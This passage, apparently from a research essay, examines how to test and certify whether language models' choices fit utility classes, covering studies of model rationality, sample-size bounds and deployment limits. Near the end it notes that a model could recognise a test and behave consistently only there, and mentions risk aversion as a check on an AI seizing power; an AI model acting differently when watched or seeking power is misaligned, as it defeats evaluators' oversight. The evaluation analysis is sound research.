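| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 0.122 | 1.8 points |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.644 | 2.4 points |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 0.322 | 2.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 0.763 | 3.0 points |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.824 | 3.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.920 | 4.1 points |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.327 | 6.6 points |

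By this measure, the disturbance is smallest for Gemma 4, which has the worst score. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score even though its disturbance is the second largest. It responds so weakly to the portfolios that even a disturbance equivalent to four points of return barely changes its odds.

Upadhyay, in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found a similar gap between pairs and longer lists. He asked four small open models to recommend films, using data from the MovieLens ratings site, and checked four conditions:

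| Condition | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 30–59% |
| Contraction: a film chosen from a long list is also chosen from any shorter list that includes it | 37–65% |
| Expansion: if two films tie for best on a short list, a longer list cannot make only one of them best | 4–6% |

For comparison, a system that tosses a coin for each pair is intransitive on 25% of triples. If a system picks at random from five films, then picks at random again after the evaluator removes one it did not choose, its choice will change 75% of the time. The models therefore did better than random choice on transitivity, but the worst of them came fairly close to it on contraction.

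The order of the list could explain many of the contraction failures. A model that always recommends the third film will switch to a different one whenever the evaluator removes the first or second, though its original choice is still listed. Sampling noise could also produce such switches. An evaluator can measure both effects by repeating some lists unchanged and reshuffling others without removing any film. Only violations beyond those found in these controls would then be evidence that shortening the list changes the model's preferences.

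### Does thinking before answering help?

Buchanan and Foster, like Wasson and colleagues, required models to answer immediately with a single token. Their results therefore describe models that answer without reasoning first, while many deployed systems reason before answering. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, are also no longer their developers' strongest.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on the four axioms of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They scored models by the share of decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models that reasoned before answering scored higher across several families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail "even basic rationality requirements", and that using them in economic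 settings is ungrounded.

That is hard to reconcile with the high transitivity scores in Buchanan and Foster's study, where none of the models reasoned. Differences in method may explain the discrepancy. Buchanan and Foster cancelled out the position bias before scoring transitivity, and two numbers fully described each of their options. Tak and colleagues scored a wider set of axioms on more varied questions. A model can therefore rank portfolios consistently on average and still give many inconsistent individual answers.

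Some of the improvement may come from better arithmetic. In their tests of continuity and independence, Tak and colleagues instructed the models to maximise their money. Questions with that goal have a right answer, and reasoning helps a model calculate it. A high score therefore shows that the model can follow a stated goal, not that it has consistent preferences of its own.

They did find a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, without such an instruction. With reasoning switched on, the model changed its choice between a sure amount and a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value equalled the sure amount. It also weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities and showed little aversion to losses.

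If this result holds more widely, reasoning may change a model's preferences as well as make them more consistent. The 12 models that answered immediately were all risk-averse, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning was close to risk-neutral. A developer who wanted a risk-averse system, as Forethought recommends, could not rely on a test of the model's immediate answers.

Emotional prompts also changed models' preferences far more than their consistency scores. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B that it was afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth much more than the sure amount, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. A model could therefore pass a consistency test in one emotional setting even if its choices reverse in another.

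### Do larger models have more coherent utilities?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that models' values become more coherent with size. They also found some of the resulting goals unappealing. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) then tested models' preferences by varying the parameters of the questions and found that substantial incoherence remained. Andrews, who summarises both papers, considers the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding about coherence contested.

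The two findings can both be true, because Mazeika and colleagues describe how coherence changes with model size, while Ajayi and colleagues describe how much incoherence remains. A large model may contradict itself less than a small one and still do so often. The disagreement is over whether models are now coherent enough for a single utility function to describe their values. To settle it, an evaluator could fit a utility function to one set of questions and test how well it predicts the answers to altered versions of those questions.

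Averaging responses probably affects whether a model appears consistent. An evaluator who pools responses over different orders and wordings may find a stable ranking, as Wasson and colleagues did, but comparing the responses across those versions can reveal contradictions in the same model.

Whether coherence rises with size also depends on the property. In two of the model families that Buchanan and Foster tested, the larger model was more transitive but treated identical options less equally:

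| Model | Transitivity | Equal treatment of identical options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.269 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 |

The second column partly reflects decisiveness, since the larger models give more extreme probabilities in general. But the difference still matters in practice, because a decisive model with a position bias will choose by position more often when the options are equal.

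*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) also found that progress differs between tasks. The researchers gave prominent model families experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. On questions about beliefs, advanced large models often gave rational answers. On questions about preferences, larger or more advanced models answered more like people. People's choices in these experiments are often inconsistent, so a more advanced model is not necessarily closer to maximising a stable utility function. Telling the models to decide rationally reduced the biases.

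### Homotheticity, betweenness and unknown probabilities

None of these studies tests homotheticity or betweenness directly. The independence questions in Tak and colleagues' study come closest, because a preference that satisfies independence has both properties. But a model that fails an independence test may violate either property, and an overall compliance score does not show which.

Chen and colleagues varied relative prices at random, so an evaluator could use HARP to test GPT-3.5's recorded purchases for homotheticity without querying the model again. The utility formulas they fitted are all homothetic, and the good fit at the original wording suggests that the model would come close to passing. The fit is not itself a test of homotheticity, because they tried no non-homothetic formula for comparison.

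Buchanan and Foster assumed a formula that is *not* homothetic unless the agent is neutral to risk. It makes a definite prediction about what happens when the evaluator doubles every possible gain and loss, which doubles both the expected return and the standard deviation. The following portfolios all lie within the range that they used:

| Choice | Safer portfolio | Riskier portfolio | Prediction for risk aversion of 0.004 |
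|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% return, 10% deviation | 6% return, 25% deviation | riskier |
| Doubled | 6% return, 20% deviation | 12% return, 50% deviation | safer |

Four of the models, including Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini, had an estimated risk aversion of about 0.004. If they reverse their choice as the formula predicts, their preferences over gains are not homothetic. Repeating both questions in both orders would show whether a reversal is larger than the noise.

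A test of betweenness would need new questions, because none of these experiments asks models to compare two lotteries with a mixture of them.

All these tests also leave out the common situation in which the system has to judge the probabilities itself. *Subjective expected utility* is the class of preferences that can be explained by one set of beliefs about the probabilities and one utility function. In August 2026, Andrews wrote that revealed-preference tests of this class on language models appeared not to exist. He proposed giving a model a budget to divide between claims that pay out in different states of the world, without stating the odds, and applying Echenique and Saito's exact test to the purchases.

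Two results bear on what such a test might find. Yamin and colleagues (2026), cited by Andrews, asked models for probability estimates, which did not fully explain the models' decisions. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a gamble with even odds and one with the same stakes but unknown odds, it strongly preferred the known odds. One such choice does not refute subjective expected utility, because the model may assign the unknown gamble a less than even chance of winning. To rule this out, the evaluator can also offer a bet on the opposite outcome. If the model strictly prefers the known odds to both bets, no single set of probabilities explains its choices, since the two unknown probabilities would each have to be below one half and still add up to one.

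## Can a passed test certify a deployed model?

When a system passes a test, an evaluator might conclude any of three things:

- *Fit*: some member of the utility class rationalises the observed choices.
- *Closeness*: the system's choices, including those nobody has observed, are within a stated margin of some member's choices.
- *Membership*: the system belongs to the class.

An exact test establishes by calculation alone whether a model's past choices fit the utility class, but anyone who deploys the model cares about its future choices. If the evaluator drew the questions at random, finite data can also support the claim that the model is close to some system in the class, but not that it belongs to the class, because a system outside the class can be arbitrarily close to one inside it.

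Suppose one system always spends half its income on each of two goods, so its preferences are homothetic. A second system does the same unless the first good's price is between 1.5 and 1.501, when it spends a larger share on that good as its income rises. If the evaluator draws prices uniformly between 1 and 2, the exception affects about one purchase in a thousand, and a test of 100 purchases will miss it about 90% of the time. More purchases would help, but any fixed number would probably miss a narrow enough exception.

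The smoothness that Gauthier and colleagues assume rules out sudden exceptions like this one, but it doesn't rule out a system whose purchases all differ very slightly from a homothetic system's. A homothetic system's purchases usually satisfy HARP with some room to spare, so they would still pass after small enough changes.

A test can settle whether a system's choices fit a utility class only if the list of possible questions is finite and the system answers without noise. For example, an evaluator can ask about all 28 pairs of eight options. The questions a deployed model may face don't form a finite list, so a passed test can't certify that its choices fit the class.

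### Putting the burden of proof on the system

The usual test starts from the hypothesis that the system belongs to the class, and the system passes unless its choices provide enough evidence against that hypothesis. A developer who wants a pass therefore has an incentive to run a weak test with as few questions as possible.

To certify that a system is close to the stated utility class, the evaluator starts from the null hypothesis that it is outside the margin, and certifies the system only after rejecting that hypothesis. Asking too few questions then makes certification harder. Drug regulators use the same approach when a manufacturer has to show that a generic drug is equivalent to the original.

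Under the power guarantee of Gauthier and colleagues, passing an exact test with enough questions can be read as a certificate that the system is within the margin, with a 5% risk of error. If the test rejects every system outside the margin with probability at least 95%, such a system passes at most 5% of the time. But the guarantee assumes noiseless answers and a known limit on how fast demand changes, and the test can require millions of questions.

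The 5% is the chance that a system outside the margin gets a certificate, not the chance that a certified system is outside the margin. Suppose evaluators test 1,000 systems and only ten are within the margin. Even if all ten get certificates, up to about 50 of the other 990 may too, and then most certificates would be wrong.

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, also reverse the burden of proof, but they try to reject the hypothesis that the consumer chooses at random. They keep the budgets fixed and shuffle the ratios in which the consumer bought the goods. If the consumer picks ratios without regard to prices, every order is equally likely. The test rejects randomness if the real order has a higher CCEI than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. It is valid for any number of purchases, and it works for other utility classes if the evaluator replaces the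 CCEI with a suitable index.

A system outside the class can pass this test. The earlier agent with constant absolute risk aversion (α = 0.01), for example, is not homothetic. With an income of 3,000 and price pairs of (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 4), the ratio of its first payout to its second is 1.00, 1.07, 1.15 and 1.24. These purchases satisfy HARP, but matching the same ratios to the prices in any of the other 23 orders would violate it. A random order would therefore do this well only one time in 24 (4.2%), so a test based on the homothetic efficiency index rejects randomness at the 5% level.

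The test can also fail a perfectly consistent system. If a system always buys equal quantities of both goods, shuffling the ratios changes nothing, so the test cannot distinguish it from a random chooser with any amount of data.

### A certificate from predictions

For pairwise choices, an evaluator can certify closeness with far fewer assumptions by predicting the system's answers:

1. Choose the distribution from which to draw questions.
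2. Ask a first batch of questions and fit a utility function from the class to the answers.
3. Fix that function, so that later answers cannot change it.
4. Draw 299 new questions independently from the distribution and ask the system.
5. Certify the system if the function predicts all 299 answers.

Let r be the *miss rate*, the share of all questions in the distribution on which the function would predict the wrong answer. The probability of no misses in n independent questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1% and n is 299, this is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%, and if r is higher, the probability is lower. A test of 299 questions with no misses therefore bounds the miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. This is the minimum number, since with 298 questions the probability would be just over 5%. For other small bounds, the number of questions needed is about 3 divided by the bound. For a bound of 0.1%, the exact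 number is 2,995.

The fitted function belongs to the class, so a low miss rate means that the system agrees with at least one function in the class on nearly all questions. The margin is then the share of questions on which the system and the fitted function disagree.

This certificate needs no smoothness assumption, and the number of fresh questions doesn't depend on how many goods or prizes there are. It needs few fresh questions because the evaluator checks one function instead of ruling out every system outside the margin. The first batch may have to be large for a good fit, but a poor fit only makes the system less likely to get a certificate. The method can also give evidence for betweenness, which the earlier checks on mixtures can only refute.

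The evaluator can allow a few misses by asking more questions. At most two misses in 628 also bounds the rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The longer test is much kinder to systems that are well within the margin:

| True miss rate | Certified: no misses in 299 | Certified: at most two in 628 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

The evaluator has to choose the rule in advance and count every attempt. If a developer can take the 299-question test ten times, a system with a 1% miss rate has a 40% chance of at least one run with no misses.

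A 1% limit on the average also allows rare but serious departures. A system that departs from the fitted function on one question in 10,000 has a 97% chance of showing no departures in the test, but if it makes a million decisions a day, it would depart from the function a hundred times daily.

### Noise sets a floor

Suppose each of the system's answers is reversed with probability q, as in the earlier examples of random flips. If the function mispredicts the system's *usual* answer on a share m of questions, the miss rate is

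m(1 − q) + (1 − m)q = q + m(1 − 2q).

For q below one half, the miss rate is at least q. If q is 0.1, even a perfect model of the system's preferences has a miss rate of 10%, and its chance of a run of 299 without a miss is about 2 in 100 trillion.

If the evaluator knows q, they can solve the formula for m. But the miss rate is 10% when m = 0 and 10.8% when m = 1%. Because these rates are so close, the evaluator needs about 12,500 questions to certify with 95% confidence that m is below 1%, and to have a 90% chance of certifying a system with m = 0.

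Majority votes take fewer answers if the flips are independent. At q = 0.1, the majority of nine answers is wrong only 0.09% of the time, so a system whose usual answers are all predicted correctly passes all 299 questions about 77% of the time, using 2,691 answers. However, the certificate then covers only the majority answer. If the deployed model answers each question once, its users get a flipped answer 10% of the time.

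### How much of the preference do the data reveal?

A function can predict nearly all of a system's answers and still be badly wrong about some options. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study when fitted preferences approach the true one as pairwise choices accumulate. For noiseless answers, their theorem has three main conditions:

- The options in the questions eventually come close to every possible option, and the evaluator eventually compares every pair of the options used.
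- The preferences in the class are *locally strict*. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options very close to x and y for which the first is strictly better. This excludes whole regions of indifference.
- The class is *closed*, which means that a sequence of its members cannot converge to a preference outside it.

Under these conditions, any preferences in the class that fit the answers converge to a single limit, which is the system's own preference if that preference is in the class.

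One of their examples shows why the class has to be closed. The options are amounts between 0 and 1, and the system prefers larger amounts. A V-shaped utility function that gives 0 the same utility as 1, falls to its lowest point at 0.001, and rises steadily from there ranks all amounts above 0.001 correctly. If the evaluator asks about smaller amounts but never about 0 itself, a similar function with its lowest point even closer to 0 will still fit the system's choices, although it too ranks 0 as joint best with 1.

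The prediction certificate has the same weakness. If the evaluator draws pairs of amounts uniformly, the function with its lowest point at 0.001 has a miss rate of only about 0.1%, so it would predict all 299 choices correctly about 74% of the time, yet be completely wrong about whether the system would rather have something than nothing. Requiring utility to be increasing excludes this function. An evaluator who cares about a particular option should also ask the system about it directly.

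When answers are noisy, Chambers and colleagues choose the preference in the class that disagrees with the fewest observed choices. This estimate converges to the true preference if the system picks the better option more than half the time whenever it is not indifferent. The evaluator does not need to know the error rates.

Their bounds on the number of questions can be enormous, though. For expected utility with three prizes, the bound grows as 1/η¹⁶, where η is the permitted error in the utilities, so halving η multiplies the bound by 65,536. This holds even if the error rate stays safely below one half for every pair. The bound is only an upper limit, and the number of questions actually needed may be far smaller. The bound is so much larger than 299 partly because recovering a utility function requires estimating the utilities accurately, while the certificate only limits mistakes on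 typical questions.

Even knowing the preference may not be enough to recover the utility numbers, because many functions represent the same ranking. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that converging preferences do not guarantee converging utilities, even when the utility representation is unique in the decision theorist's sense. It also proves that utilities do converge when preferences do in several standard models of choice between monetary bets, where more money in every state is always better. An evaluator who recovers the preferences of a subjective expected-utility maximiser from such bets can therefore also recover its beliefs and its attitude to risk.

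### If an axiom almost holds

Closeness can also be defined by how badly a system violates an axiom. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) proves that a preference that almost satisfies certain axioms has a utility function close to one that satisfies them exactly.

A lottery's *value* is the probability p at which the agent finds the lottery exactly as good as a p chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise. Under expected utility, the value of a mixture of lotteries is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. If an agent's value for every mixture is within ε of this average, and there are d + 1 prizes, then some expected-utility function is within dε of the agent's value for every lottery. With three prizes and ε = 0.02, the gap is less than 0.04, so if this function rates one lottery at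 least 0.08 above another, the agent must rank them the same way.

The earlier disappointment-averse agent is close to expected utility but outside it. By this measure, the agent values a certain $3,000 at 0.824. Expected utility would then give a 25% chance of $3,000 a value of 0.206, but the agent values it at 0.182. This gap is no larger than about 0.034 for any lottery over the three prizes. The expected-utility function correctly predicts that the agent prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The function assigns 0.206 to a 25% chance of $3,000 and 0.200 to a 20% chance of $4,000, so it wrongly predicts that the agent prefers the first. All its wrong predictions are on pairs with assigned values less than 0.07 apart.

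A bound of this kind covers every pair of lotteries, including those that a random sample would rarely contain. But the bound holds only if the axiom holds approximately for *every* mixture, and a finite set of questions can test only the mixtures it includes. The bound is also weaker if the evaluator measures violations of the independence axiom instead. With three prizes, it is then 9ε, or 0.18 for ε = 0.02.

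For homothetic preferences, violations at large sizes matter most. Here, the value of a bundle is the number c for which c units of every good would be equally good. Suppose a system values some bundle at 10, and values k times that bundle at 10k, give or take 5, for any k. It then values a thousand copies at between 9,995 and 10,005, or almost exactly 10 per copy. An error that never exceeds a fixed amount becomes negligible relative to the value of a large enough bundle. Chambers and Echenique conclude that some exactly homothetic utility function is then arbitrarily close to the system's own. Serious departures from homotheticity must therefore keep growing with size.

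The agent with constant absolute risk aversion values a coin flip between $1 and nothing at about 50 cents, as a risk-neutral agent would, but it values a flip for $100 at $38 and one for $1,000 at only $69. An evaluator who tested it with only small bets would find it nearly homothetic.

### What changes in deployment

A prediction certificate applies to the distribution of questions that the evaluator used. The bound weakens in proportion to how much more likely a question can be in use than in the test. If no question is more than ten times as likely, a miss rate below 1% in the test means a rate below 10% in use. The certificate gives no bound for questions that the test could never have drawn. For example, a risk-neutral utility function might predict nearly all of the agent's choices between bets of up to $10 and still overvalue a $1,000 coin flip sevenfold.

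The calculation also assumes that misses occur independently. If the evaluator writes 30 question templates and fills each with about ten sets of numbers, a model may get all the versions of a template right or all of them wrong. The test then effectively has only 30 questions, and a clean run puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 9.5% rather than 1%. Asking many questions in one conversation creates a similar problem, because the model can make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the model will be used in long conversations, the evaluator should sample whole conversations and count each as one observation.

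The sample-size guarantees for budget data assume that choices change gradually as the question changes, and a model that reacts sharply to rewording may break this assumption. The prediction certificate doesn't need the assumption, but the evaluator has to treat the wording as part of the question and draw it at random too. Andrews suggests having a second model generate new problems based on the first model's past answers. This is a good way to find violations, but the evaluator shouldn't include those problems among the 299 because they aren't a random sample of the questions in use.

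A certificate applies to one version of a system, defined by its weights, system prompt, sampling settings and reasoning mode. Changing any of these may change the system's choices. After each update, the evaluator can keep the fitted function and ask 299 fresh questions, which takes much less work than starting again. If the new version fails, either its preferences have changed but still fit the class, or they no longer fit it. Fitting a new function would help to show which.

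No sample of test questions can show that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A model that recognises the test and gives consistent answers only there would still qualify for the certificate under every calculation above. The evaluator can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of the model's real decisions, which also removes the mismatch between test questions and real ones. However, real decisions rarely come as two clearly described options, so the evaluator may have to guess what the alternatives were.

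### Do consistency scores carry over between settings?

The best direct evidence comes from people. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 Chinese supermarket shoppers with the same shoppers' choices in an experiment. In the experiment, each shopper made 22 decisions about dividing tokens between two accounts, one of which, chosen at random, would pay out.

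Shoppers who were more consistent in the experiment were no more consistent than other shoppers in the supermarket. The correlation was close to zero for the CCEI and for three other indices, including the Houtman–Maks index. In a second experiment, 302 shoppers made decisions about risk, sharing and food, and their consistency scores on the three tasks were moderately correlated. Within the supermarket, correlations in consistency between types of food and between years were generally low.

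Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be a set of separate skills. Supermarket choices were more random and changed with the season, the time of day and discounts, while choices in the experiment depended more on learning, simple rules and cognitive ability. Measurement could also explain part of the missing correlation. The supermarket data combine a month's purchases into one bundle, and a shopper's household may contain several people with different tastes. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the power of the tests, but this did not change the main result.

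A zero correlation means that a person's score in the experiment does not help predict whether that person will do better or worse than others in the supermarket. That is a serious problem for choosing between two models. The correlation could be zero even if everyone scored between 0.97 and 1 in both settings, so it does not show that people are inconsistent in either. To certify one model, the evaluator needs to know its miss rate in use, which a correlation across people cannot provide.

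The evidence on language models also gives little reason to assume that test scores carry over to deployment. Rewording the prices lowered GPT-3.5's scores, and deployment usually changes the setting more than that.

### Is a certificate worth having?

Andrews argues that checks based on axioms are useful because they need no correct answers or human ratings. For example, suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain and a 50% chance that it won't. At those odds, a bettor can sell the model a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains for 30 cents, and one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't for 25 cents. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor gains 5 cents whatever the weather. A developer can use this guaranteed gain as a penalty in training. The penalty is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the model's answers.

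Some evidence links consistency to performance. Paleka and colleagues (2025), cited by Andrews, found that language models with more consistent forecasts also made more accurate ones. Chandak and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to forecast real events made its forecasts more consistent, although the training did not target consistency. These results concern beliefs, where there is a correct answer, so they don't show that consistent preferences lead to better decisions.

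Training on the penalties could also make the checks less informative. A model can bring its GARP penalty to zero by always splitting its income equally between two goods, whatever they are. Andrews presents the penalties as a complement to other training signals.

Coherence also does not determine the system's goals. A prediction certificate reveals somewhat more about them than a bare pass, because it includes a specific utility function that people can examine. They can see, for example, if it places no value on the evaluator's money. But the function covers only the options in the questions. A function fitted to choices between portfolios contains no information about whether the model would lie to a client.

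Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. In their view, people's preferences are built from reasons and values, some of which cannot be measured on a single scale. They would prefer AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on.

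An agent can have gaps in its preferences and still act sensibly. Suppose an assistant compares job offers for someone. Job A is near the person's family, A+ is the same job with slightly higher pay, and B is abroad. The assistant ranks A+ above A but has no ranking between B and either of them. If an evaluator forces it to choose, it may pick A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A. These choices form a cycle, so the assistant fails the test. But nobody can use the cycle to take money from the assistant if it refuses A after giving up A+. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend designing tool-like systems with such *locally coherent* preferences, which no single utility function represents.

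The two positions differ less than they seem to. Andrews's tests hold the model's role fixed within each batch, so they do not require one utility function across all roles. He also notes that evaluators can choose weaker axioms, such as ones that allow a preference for known odds over unknown ones. The remaining dispute is whether a model should have complete preferences even within one role. If it shouldn't, the evaluator could let it answer "no preference", but would then need a different test, because the standard tests treat every choice as part of a complete ranking.

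A developer may also want a model to fit a certain utility class for a practical reason unrelated to rationality. Forethought's case for risk-averse AIs, for example, rests on what such a system would do if it had a chance to seize power. For this purpose, a certificate of risk aversion would be useful only if it covered gambles for enormous amounts of money or computing power. Such gambles are so rare in ordinary use that 299 questions drawn from it would probably include none. The developer could certify the model separately on invented gambles of that size, but would still have to assume that it would choose the same way if the offer were real.
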